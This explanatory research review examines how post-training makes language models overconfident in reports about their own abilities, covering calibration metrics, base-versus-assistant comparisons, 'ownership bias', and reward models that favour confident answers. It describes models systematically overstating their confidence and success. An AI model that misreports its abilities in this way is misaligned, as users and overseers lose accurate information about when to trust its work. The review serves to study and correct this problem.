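# How post-training distorts what language models report about their own abilities

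## What a model's report about its own abilities is, and how it is checked

In research on language models, a self-report is anything a model writes about its own knowledge, abilities, limits, behaviour or internal state. Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then turn it into an assistant or an agent through post-training. An assistant will readily answer questions about itself, such as whether it can fix a certain bug. Researchers check such an answer by recording it, having the model attempt the task, and comparing the answer with the result.

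Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) describe one such case in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They gave a mathematics problem to Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that newer releases have superseded, and let it choose between solving the problem itself and handing it to a stronger system. The model chose to solve it, but all five answers it produced were wrong. One right answer would have counted as being able to solve the problem.

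Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving a Python task before attempting it. The prompt showed the model the task, told it to reply with only a percentage, and warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". In a separate conversation, the same model wrote the code, and the researchers checked whether it worked. Over 1,140 tasks, every model they tested predicted more successes than it achieved. The newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded.

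Even a developer who can test a model may want to fall back on the model's own account of its abilities where testing is missing or impractical. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) points out that tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model will meet. Long tasks that involve tools and several parties are also expensive to stage.

### Four kinds of self-report

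"I know this" is a claim about the information a model has. In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) trained models to estimate the probability that they would answer a question correctly, before they had proposed any answer. The paper called this P(IK), for "I know", and distinguished it from P(True), the probability that a particular answer is right. P(IK) usually came from an extra output layer rather than from text the model wrote.

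In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask a model, after it has answered a hard exam question, whether it thinks it knows how to solve the problem. The model scores if it says yes after a right answer or no after a wrong one. The resulting percentage is easy to misread, because a model that always says yes gets a score equal to its accuracy. On an easy test, a strong model could look self-aware without distinguishing the questions it got right from those it got wrong.

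"I can do this task" is a forecast of performance. Confidence reported before the attempt is called in-advance confidence, to distinguish it from after-the-fact confidence, which is reported once the work is finished. Models that reason at length before replying blur this distinction, since they can solve a short task in their hidden reasoning and then "predict" the result. Barkan and colleagues therefore switched reasoning off for their single-step tasks. Whether a model "can" do a task also depends on how many attempts it gets. Yang and colleagues calculate that a model that solves a problem one time in five has about a 67% chance of at least one success in five tries (1 − 0.8⁵), so it will probably solve the problem if allowed five attempts but probably fail if allowed only one.

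A report such as "I would behave this way" is about what the model does, whether or not it does it well. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested such reports with a school-level word problem. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since superseded, correctly answered 623. After a short misleading statement was inserted, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When shown the edit and asked whether it would change their final answer, both models said no.

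Reports of this kind are sometimes accurate even when nobody trained the model to make them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure.

A model's claims about what is happening inside it are the hardest to check, because there is no outward behaviour to compare them with. One solution is to change the model's internal state in a known way and see whether the model reports the change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a concept-injection experiment in which the researcher Jack Lindsey did this. He added a pattern corresponding to a concept, such as writing in capitals, to a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. He then asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, and in some trials it named the concept.

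Success with one kind of report is weak evidence about another. Zeng and colleagues count a behavioural report as correct whenever it matches what the model does, whether it came from internal access, cues in the prompt or general knowledge of how language models behave. If the experiment is sound, however, a report about an injected concept has to come from internal access. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) review these abilities separately and find mixed results for most.

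### How a base model becomes an assistant

The base model learns to predict the next piece of text in material that people mostly wrote about things other than the model. According to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), the philosopher Robert Long argued in 2023 that this is a reason to distrust self-reports, because the model is trained to reproduce text faithfully rather than to make true statements about itself. Post-training changes what the model is trained to do, usually in several steps.

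Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, normally comes first. Developers collect example responses to instructions and train the model to make each word of those responses more probable, which rewards imitation. If an example response declines to translate a passage of Basque, the model learns to decline whether or not it can translate Basque.

Preference training follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to their choices, and the assistant learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but no separate reward model, and directly raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Both methods train the assistant to give responses that readers prefer. A reader can tell whether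 "Yes, I can do that" sounds helpful, and may catch an obvious falsehood, but rarely has a record of how often this model succeeds at that task.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reader with an automatic check. The model works through a mathematics problem or a piece of code and receives 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it is not. As Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance earns as little as a mistake, so guessing is always worthwhile. Any confidence the model states has no effect on the reward. Most benchmarks score answers the same way, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that this gives developers little reason to discourage guessing.

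Accurate self-description can arise as a by-product of post-training, but no standard step rewards it. Post-training still changes how models describe themselves. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) compares 67 base models with their post-trained versions on questionnaires about inner life. In 62 of the 67 pairs, the post-trained model made stronger claims to warmth, absorption and meaning. Post-training also suppressed first-person claims to experiences considered unsafe, though the models still readily attributed such experiences to others. The questionnaires do not measure ability, but the results show that training can change what a model says about itself without anyone checking whether it is true.

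Developers can add the missing reward. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and they subtract a penalty from the usual reward:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a correct answer with full confidence scores 1 and a wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. By the same formula, a wrong answer with full confidence scores −1.

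Under this rule, a model maximizes its expected reward by being honest. If its chance of being right is p and it states a confidence of q, its expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. The expected reward is then p², which is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right. This works only if the penalty is bounded. With an unbounded penalty, such as the logarithmic score, a model could earn more reward by giving answers it is sure are wrong and stating no confidence in them.

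### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, seven in ten of the answers it gives at 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish the probabilities a model assigns to the words it produces, the confidence it writes out (verbalised confidence), and signals such as hedging or refusing. One of these can be well calibrated while another is not, and a user normally sees only the text.

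Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary. The researcher sorts N answers into M groups, or bins, by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A calibration error of zero is perfect. The result depends on how the predictions are divided into bins. Li and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. A model can also reach zero by always stating its overall success rate, without distinguishing any task from any other.

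The Brier score is the average over all answers of (q − c)², the penalty in the modified reward. Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when each stated confidence equals the true probability of success. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

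An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Two models each attempt ten tasks and solve six. Model A's stated chance of success is 90% on every task. Model B's is 95% on the six tasks it goes on to solve and 85% on the four it fails.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 90% | 91% |
| Tasks solved | 60% | 60% |
| Overconfidence | 30 points | 31 points |
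| ECE (ten equal-width bins) | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model B is the worse of the two on both overconfidence and ECE. (Its ECE drops to 0.31 if all its answers are put in a single bin, which is an example of the bin problem.) But its reports are far more useful. Someone who has seen these results can read anything above 90% as "will succeed" and anything below as "will fail", and be right on all ten tasks. Ten results are too few to show whether this rule holds on new tasks.

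Replacing each of Model A's 90% estimates with 60% would correct its average confidence, bringing its ECE to zero and its Brier score down to 0.24. Its AUROC would stay at 0.5, because any rule that converts one stated number into another would still give all ten tasks the same number, so it couldn't identify the four failures.

Both situations occur in practice. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained with RLHF looked poorly calibrated, and that adjusting a single number, the temperature, largely fixed this on several tests. The temperature controls how sharply a model favours its top options. This case is close to Model B. Liu and colleagues report that where confidence carries too little information, changing the temperature does not make it informative.

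An RLVR-trained model in the experiments by Damani and colleagues resembles Model A. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, it was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that reported 100% confidence on every question would have produced the same figures. Word probabilities show a similar problem in code generation. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), average confidence on one benchmark differed by 0.007 to 0.012 between programs that passed their tests and programs that failed, and on a harder benchmark some models had higher average confidence in programs that failed. A small average gap can still separate the two groups if scores barely vary, but a reversed gap misleads anyone who takes high confidence as a sign that a program works.

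### Two uses, and the comparison that isolates post-training

Researchers have proposed two main uses for self-reports, risk assessment and elicitation. In risk assessment, the accuracy of the report is itself part of the risk. Barkan and colleagues observe that a failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict which steps will fail is more dangerous if misused. Elicitation is the work testers do to make a model show its full ability, for example by improving prompts, supplying tools, allowing more attempts or fine-tuning. An accurate report could lead testers to an ability they had missed, while a false denial could lead them to stop looking too soon.

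For either use, it matters whether post-training improved or damaged the report. Comparing an old model with a new one can't show this, because the two also differ in size, data and general ability. A cleaner comparison uses the same model before and after post-training. Damani and colleagues started all their training runs from one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, which has since been superseded. On HotpotQA, ordinary RLVR raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and cut ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, but AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50. ECE fell because the model was right more often, so its high confidence was wrong less often, rather than because its self-knowledge improved. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Training the same base model with the added penalty gave an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA, with almost the same accuracy as RLVR.

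Comparing a base model's reports with those of its post-trained version is difficult. A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so a poor report from it may reflect the format of the question. Post-training also changes the ability being reported on, so Yang and colleagues test each model again after training instead of reusing its old results. Outsiders can seldom make the comparison for the leading commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures.

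## Confidence before and after chat training in the same models

Some developers of open-weight models publish the base model along with the finished assistant, so anyone can compare the two. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six such pairs: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 and 30 billion, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 27 billion. Newer releases have replaced all of them. The paper calls the assistants "instruction-tuned", but these released versions may also have gone through preference training and reinforcement learning.

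The main test was MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. At this stage the researchers looked at the probability each model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, rather than asking the model how sure it was. They took the most probable letter as the model's answer.

### Separating the weights from the chat format

An assistant differs from its base model in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and in how people prompt it. An assistant normally receives text in a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, earlier studies had always tested assistants in this format, so either the weights or the template could have caused the overconfidence those studies found. The new study tested the base model with a plain-text prompt, the post-trained model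 with the same prompt, and the post-trained model with its chat template.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained with template | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
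| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 68.1% | 72.9% | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1 points on the plain prompt. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of calibration error. The base version of Qwen3-4B, for example, answered 67.7% of the questions correctly with an ECE of 0.04. After post-training, on the same prompt, it answered 69.8% correctly, but its ECE rose to 0.24 and its Brier score worsened from 0.17 to 0.24. The template then changed its ECE by only 0.002. Higher accuracy alone would have made the model less overconfident, so its confidence must have risen much more than its accuracy.

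Model families differ widely, which the averages don't show. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B, with its template, got 42% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.42, the same as if it had been certain of every answer. In the two Llama models, the template added about as much calibration error as the weights. Each added about 5 points in the 8B model, while in the 70B model the weights added 2.2 points and the template 2.9. The paper's conclusion that post-training itself is the main cause therefore holds for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3.1.

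Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found a change in the same direction with a different kind of question. They asked five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters 22,267 factual questions without answer options, and calculated confidence from the probabilities of the words in each answer. Calibration error rose from between 0.02 and 0.10 in the base models to between 0.26 and 0.40 in the assistants. The number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence rose from between 38 and 104 per base model to between 560 and 2,061 per assistant, an increase of 10 to 35 times. Unlike on MMLU, accuracy fell after post-training, by 8 to 11 points. This explains part of the rise in calibration error, but in every pair calibration error rose by more than twice as much as accuracy fell.

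Huang and colleagues also removed the chat template from three of the assistants and concluded that the weights caused most of the near-certain errors. Their own counts support this only weakly and suggest a larger role for the template. Mistral-7B made 63 such errors as a base model, 864 as an assistant on a plain prompt and 1,630 with the template, so the weights account for about half of the increase. By the same calculation, they account for about a third in Qwen3-8B and 15% in LLaMA-3-8B. These shares are rough, since the paper's main comparison has different totals for the same Qwen3-8B pair. Even without the template, post-training made all three models more overconfident.

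### Confidence in one's own answer

The probability a model gives to an answer letter doesn't appear in its reply to the user, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked for confidence directly, in three ways. They measured P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct, and they asked for a percentage and for a phrase from a seven-step scale running from "very low" to "very high". They asked about each question's four options separately, regardless of which one the model would have picked. Only one of the four is correct, so a calibrated model's confidence would average 25%.

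The assistants were still less well calibrated than the base models when asked directly for their confidence. With P(True), the average ECE was 0.10 for the base models and 0.29 for the assistants in chat format. With percentages it was 0.39 and 0.61, and with phrases 0.34 and 0.50. The base models' high error with percentages and phrases may partly reflect their trouble following instructions.

The researchers suspected that the assistants were especially overconfident about answers they took to be their own. To test this, they gave each model a question and one of the answer options, placed either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message, and asked how likely the option was to be correct. When the option appeared as the model's own answer, average confidence across the six models was higher by 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8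 with phrases. The researchers call this "ownership bias". The gap varied widely between models. With percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it had good reason to. A model that was mainly trying to please the user would instead have been more confident in the user's answer. In ordinary use the inference would be sensible, since a model usually gives the answer it finds most probable. It was a mistake in this experiment because the researchers had presented all four options as the model's own answers, including the three wrong ones. Only one option could be correct, so confidence in the four should have added up to 100%. It added up to between 198% and 315% for the model's "own" answers, depending on how the researchers asked, and between 135% and 243%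 for the user's.

The bias also appeared when the models had generated the answers themselves. On school-level maths problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without the options, the average gap was between 7.5 and 19.6 points. GPT-5.2, a commercial model that OpenAI has since replaced, showed gaps on MMLU of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points for P(True), percentages and phrases, respectively. Both the percentage and phrase versions used "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, so the wording may account for some of the effect, along with the position of the answer.

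Kadavath and colleagues noticed in 2022 that base models tended to rate their own samples as plausible, even though a base model has no explicit way to distinguish its own text from someone else's. A chat template provides one by labeling who is speaking.

As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose letting the model answer, pasting its answer into a new user message, and only then asking how confident it is. Without any retraining, this cut average ECE from 0.29 to 0.19 with P(True), from 0.61 to 0.43 with percentages, and from 0.50 to 0.24 with phrases. With phrases, the error fell below the base models' 0.34, but with P(True) it was still about twice the base models' P(True) error.

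Lowering a model's confidence can reduce its calibration error (ECE) without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that ignored the question and gave every option 25% would have an ECE of zero in this test and a Brier score of 0.19. After the remedy, the assistants' average Brier score was slightly better than that with phrases (0.18), but worse with P(True) (0.21) and percentages (0.35).

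### Earlier results, and which step to blame

The idea that post-training harms calibration dates from 2022 and 2023. Kadavath and colleagues, working mostly with base models of up to 52 billion parameters, found that P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better when the model first saw several of its own attempts at the question. P(IK) estimates, which a model makes before proposing an answer, were good on the trivia questions used to train it (AUROC 0.86) but much weaker on a word-completion task left out of training (0.61). Their RLHF model looked poorly calibrated until they raised its temperature to 2.5, and they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that a temperature change would not fix.

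OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known. On part of MMLU, the pre-trained GPT-4 was "highly calibrated", and the post-trained version was clearly less well calibrated. The two versions were about equally accurate on multiple-choice questions from the exams OpenAI tested them on, so post-training had changed the model's confidence without much changing its accuracy.

Neither study could show which step was responsible. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied the steps one at a time to LLaMA-7B, an early open model. Instruction tuning worsened calibration, and longer training usually worsened it further. Synthetic examples written by another model did more harm than examples written by volunteers, which the researchers attributed to the synthetic set being more repetitive. The harm was much smaller with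 LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Applying RLHF to the instruction-tuned model hardly changed calibration.

This last result is weaker evidence than it seems that RLHF is harmless. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the RLHF step too, and they had just found that LoRA protects calibration. They also took the preferences from GPT-4's rankings of responses rather than from people. A fuller RLHF run might well have harmed calibration more.

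More recent work mostly attributes miscalibration to the later steps. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with instruction tuning only, and one with instruction tuning followed by DPO. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Across more than 650 tests of this kind on many models, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, and many post-trained models were overconfident.

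Their explanation starts from the loss that a base model minimises in training, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose that on some group of questions the model gives its favourite answer 70%, but the answer is right only 60% of the time. Counting each answer simply as right or wrong, the average loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

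Lowering the confidence to 60% reduces the loss to its minimum, 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume that training on text finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, which seems plausible, though they prove only part of it. An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. It usually can't do this for a maths problem that takes several steps, and base models that reasoned step by step were indeed badly calibrated on maths.

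Training for reward doesn't encourage a model to match its probabilities to the chance that each answer is right. Suppose one answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%. A model that gives them in those proportions earns an average reward of 0.52 (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always gives the likelier answer earns 0.60. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the probability of the likelier answer towards 100%. Reward models that favour confident wording can add to this overconfidence.

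Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make a similar argument in *Know When You're Wrong*. They tested it by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning reduced its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88. DPO and GRPO (a common reinforcement learning algorithm) both made its confidence less reliable. However, the supervised run had an advantage because the training data covered all seven test tasks and included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct.

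*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised training can significantly degrade calibration on tests unlike the training data. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give the example response slightly less than full probability, reduced calibration error for every model and dataset in that study. However, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that models trained with supervised fine-tuning were much better calibrated than those trained with GRPO, even on unfamiliar data.

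The theory partly reconciles these results, because it predicts that supervised training will calibrate a model only on the kind of text it was trained on. Xie and colleagues tested on such text, whereas Zhu and colleagues trained for three rounds on a small set of chat examples and then tested on exam questions and Wikipedia facts. The theory makes no similar prediction for reinforcement learning or DPO. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six finished assistants, so their results can't show how much each training step contributed to the miscalibration.

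Post-training may destroy a model's information about which answers are right, or it may only distort the confidence numbers. The temperature fix in 2022 suggested distortion. Xie and colleagues found much the same in five more recent assistants when they asked them either to choose a label or to judge their own answer with a yes or no. Average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81, even though calibration was often poor. Huang and colleagues found a greater loss when they sampled answers repeatedly and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. This variation separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51, close to chance, in the assistants. When they resampled the assistants' near-certain errors, 68% came back as the same wrong answer. A post-trained model may therefore still have useful information about its errors that a direct question can reveal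 but repeated sampling no longer does.

### Results that point the other way

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that when models trained with RLHF stated their confidence in words or numbers, it was often better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. Most of the closed models did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the share of the most common one instead. On TriviaQA questions, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.078 by this measure and 0.024 when it stated a probability. ChatGPT's fell from 0.140 to 0.068. Asking for several guesses, with a probability for each, often helped further. On science questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.201 with one guess and 0.056 with four.

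Claude 1's stated confidence was better calibrated on TriviaQA but worse calibrated on the science questions. The gains were less consistent for Llama-2 than for the GPT models.

Tian and colleagues compared two ways of measuring the same assistant's confidence. They did not ask base models to state their confidence, so their results do not show that post-training improved stated confidence. They also found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-2-70B's token probabilities, which agrees with the later work. In the 2026 comparison, asking an assistant for its confidence did not restore calibration to its base model's level.

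Tian and colleagues scored confidence in the answer the model chose, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored confidence in all four options, so the newer result does not overturn the finding that stated confidence can be better than token probabilities. An assistant that chooses correctly 73% of the time and states 90% confidence in every option would have an ECE of 0.17 on its chosen answers and 0.65 on all four options. The newer study's average ECE of 0.61 for stated percentages is therefore compatible with much better figures in the older one.

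One older result is consistent with the ownership bias. ChatGPT's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.068 when it gave its answer and confidence together, but 0.131 when it answered first and rated the answer in a later turn. On the science questions, the figures were 0.234 and 0.340. This is only suggestive, because the answer was the model's own in both cases, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured the bias by having models rate answers in a later turn.

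*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reported a clearer benefit from instruction tuning. The test mixed 1,032 questions that nobody can answer definitively, such as whether we are alone in the universe, with 2,337 questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. A program counted a response as a hedge if it resembled a set of sentences expressing uncertainty. The score was F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions the model hedged on with the share of its hedges that were on unanswerable questions. Instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA scored higher than the models they were tuned from, and a tuned model with 13 billion parameters beat a base model with 65 billion. GPT-4 scored 75.5% on a sample of 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 84.9%.

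This is a real improvement, but mostly in recognising a type of question. A model can learn to hedge on questions about the distant future or personal taste without learning anything about which facts it knows. The scoring even discouraged models from admitting gaps in their knowledge, because "I don't know" counted as a mistake on any question that Wikipedia can answer, whether or not the model could answer it. GPT-4 answered only 43% of these questions correctly, and an early instruction-tuned GPT-3 model only 11%, so on most of them the scoring favoured a confident wrong answer over an accurate "I don't know".

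Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used only questions that have a correct answer, so their results neither replicate nor contradict this finding. An assistant can be better than its base model at declining to say whether aliens exist and still be very overconfident in its answers to exam questions. Exam questions are the closer test of a model's claims about its own knowledge.

### The models outsiders cannot compare

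OpenAI could compare GPT-4 before and after post-training because it had both versions. Outside researchers can't repeat that comparison on the leading closed models, whose developers don't release the base versions. They can still move an answer from the assistant's turn to the user's and see whether confidence changes, as in the experiment on GPT-5.2, but without the base model they can't tell how much of the overconfidence came from post-training.

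Results from open models are an uncertain guide to closed ones, because developers use different post-training methods with varying outcomes. In tests by Xie and colleagues, the post-trained 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 had an ECE below 0.04 on three of the seven tasks, but 0.32 on TriviaQA without supporting text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense expect standard training to keep damaging calibration until developers treat calibration as a main criterion in evaluating models. Only the developers of closed models have what they would need to check how post-training affected those models' calibration.

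## Reward models that prefer confident answers

If a reward model scores confident responses higher, RLHF should teach the assistant to state more confidence, whether or not it is right more often. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested both steps, first on reward models and then on assistants trained with them. The main models were Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Tulu 2 7B, all since superseded.

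### The same answer with different confidence

The researchers used RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better response and a worse one. They added an instruction to each prompt to rate one's confidence from 0 to 10, then attached ratings to the responses. They picked high ratings at random from 7 to 10 and low ratings from 0 to 3, so the rating carried no information about the quality of the response.

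Each reward model compared two copies of the same response, one with a high confidence rating and one with a low confidence rating. An unbiased reward model would favour the high rating when the response was the better of a pair and the low rating when it was the worse. The reward models consistently favoured the high rating in both cases. When the better response had a low rating and the worse one had a high rating, they chose the worse response much more often than they did without ratings. The bias varied in strength between reward models and was weaker when the researchers left out the instruction to rate confidence.

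A DPO-trained model can serve as a reward model, because the training changes the probability it assigns to a good response relative to a bad one. The DPO version of Tulu 2 showed the same bias toward confident answers.

The source of this preference is unclear. According to Leng and colleagues, the data used to train reward models rarely contain numerical confidence ratings, so the models are unlikely to have learned it from people's choices between ratings. They may have generalized from a preference for confident wording, but the experiment did not test this.

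### From the reward to the stated confidence

Leng and colleagues trained their assistants with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF. The assistant writes a response ending in, say, "Confidence: 9", and the reward model gives the whole text a single score. PPO then makes the text more probable if it scored better than expected and less probable if it scored worse. If an answer scores higher with a 9 than with a 5, the assistant gradually learns to write 9. Since this happens with wrong answers too, its confidence rating comes to depend less on whether the answer is right.

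In publicly available models, confidence ratings changed as this account predicts. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Tulu 2 gave a fairly wide range of ratings. After PPO or DPO, the ratings were mostly at the top of the scale.

The results for expected calibration error (ECE) are less clear. The paper concludes that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but when Llama3-8B answered without reasoning first, its ECE fell on four of the six tests. On CommonsenseQA it fell from 0.21 to 0.17, while accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%. On all four tests accuracy rose by more than ECE fell, so the model had probably become more confident as well as more accurate. Mistral-7B's ECE rose slightly on five of the six tests.

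Ordinary PPO may have had little effect because none of its training prompts asked for a confidence rating, so the reward model rarely had one to reward. In another run, the researchers added the request to 25% of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. After that run, Llama3-8B's average ECE over the six tests was 0.46, compared with 0.43 before RLHF and 0.41 after ordinary PPO.

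These figures also give a rough idea of the model's average confidence, which cannot exceed its accuracy plus its ECE and equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every level. For Llama3-8B, the sum was 94% before RLHF, 95% after ordinary PPO and almost 100% after training with confidence requests. This last version got 10.5% right on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, when it had to answer without showing its working, yet its scores match those of a model that gives itself 10 out of 10 every time. For Mistral-7B, the corresponding sums differed less, at 95%, 96% and 97%.

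### Correcting the reward model or the reward

If $R(y)$ is a reward model's score for a response, $y_c$ the response people chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected, its normal training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(y_c) - R(y_r)\bigr)$$

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so the loss is small when the chosen response scores much higher. For their first correction, PPO-M, Leng and colleagues fine-tuned an existing reward model on copies of each response with a high rating, h, and a low one, l:

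$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h) - R(y_c,l)\bigr) - \log \sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l) - R(y_r,h)\bigr)$$

The corrected reward model learned to favour high confidence in chosen responses and low confidence in rejected ones. It was then used for PPO.

Their other correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the rating from the response, obtains a score $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares it with a running average of recent scores, $\Delta$. With the stated confidence s rescaled to between 0 and 1, the reward is

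$$r = \hat r + w(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

The weight w was 2 in the main experiments. If a response scores 1 point below the average, full confidence lowers its score by another point and zero confidence raises it by one point. For a response 1 point above the average, these effects reverse.

The table gives results for Llama3-8B, averaged over the six tests, when the model answers without reasoning. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard measure the quality of open-ended responses, and higher scores are better.

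| Version of Llama3-8B | ECE | Accuracy | AUROC | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.43 | 51.5% | 0.55 | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.41 | 54.1% | 0.55 | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 0.46 | 53.8% | 0.51 | 7.81 | 13.4 |
| Corrected reward model (PPO-M) | 0.37 | 54.4% | 0.56 | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| Corrected reward calculation (PPO-C) | 0.33 | 53.6% | 0.54 | 7.87 | 13.7 |

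The third and fourth rows are the best evidence for the mechanism, because the two runs used the same prompts and differed only in the reward model. Correcting the reward model lowered ECE on all six tests, and did the same in Mistral-7B, where average ECE fell from 0.41 to 0.33. The reward model's bias can cause an assistant to overstate its confidence, at least when training prompts ask for confidence ratings. The experiment does not show how much of the overconfidence in released assistants comes from this bias. That depends partly on how often their training prompts asked for confidence, which developers seldom disclose.

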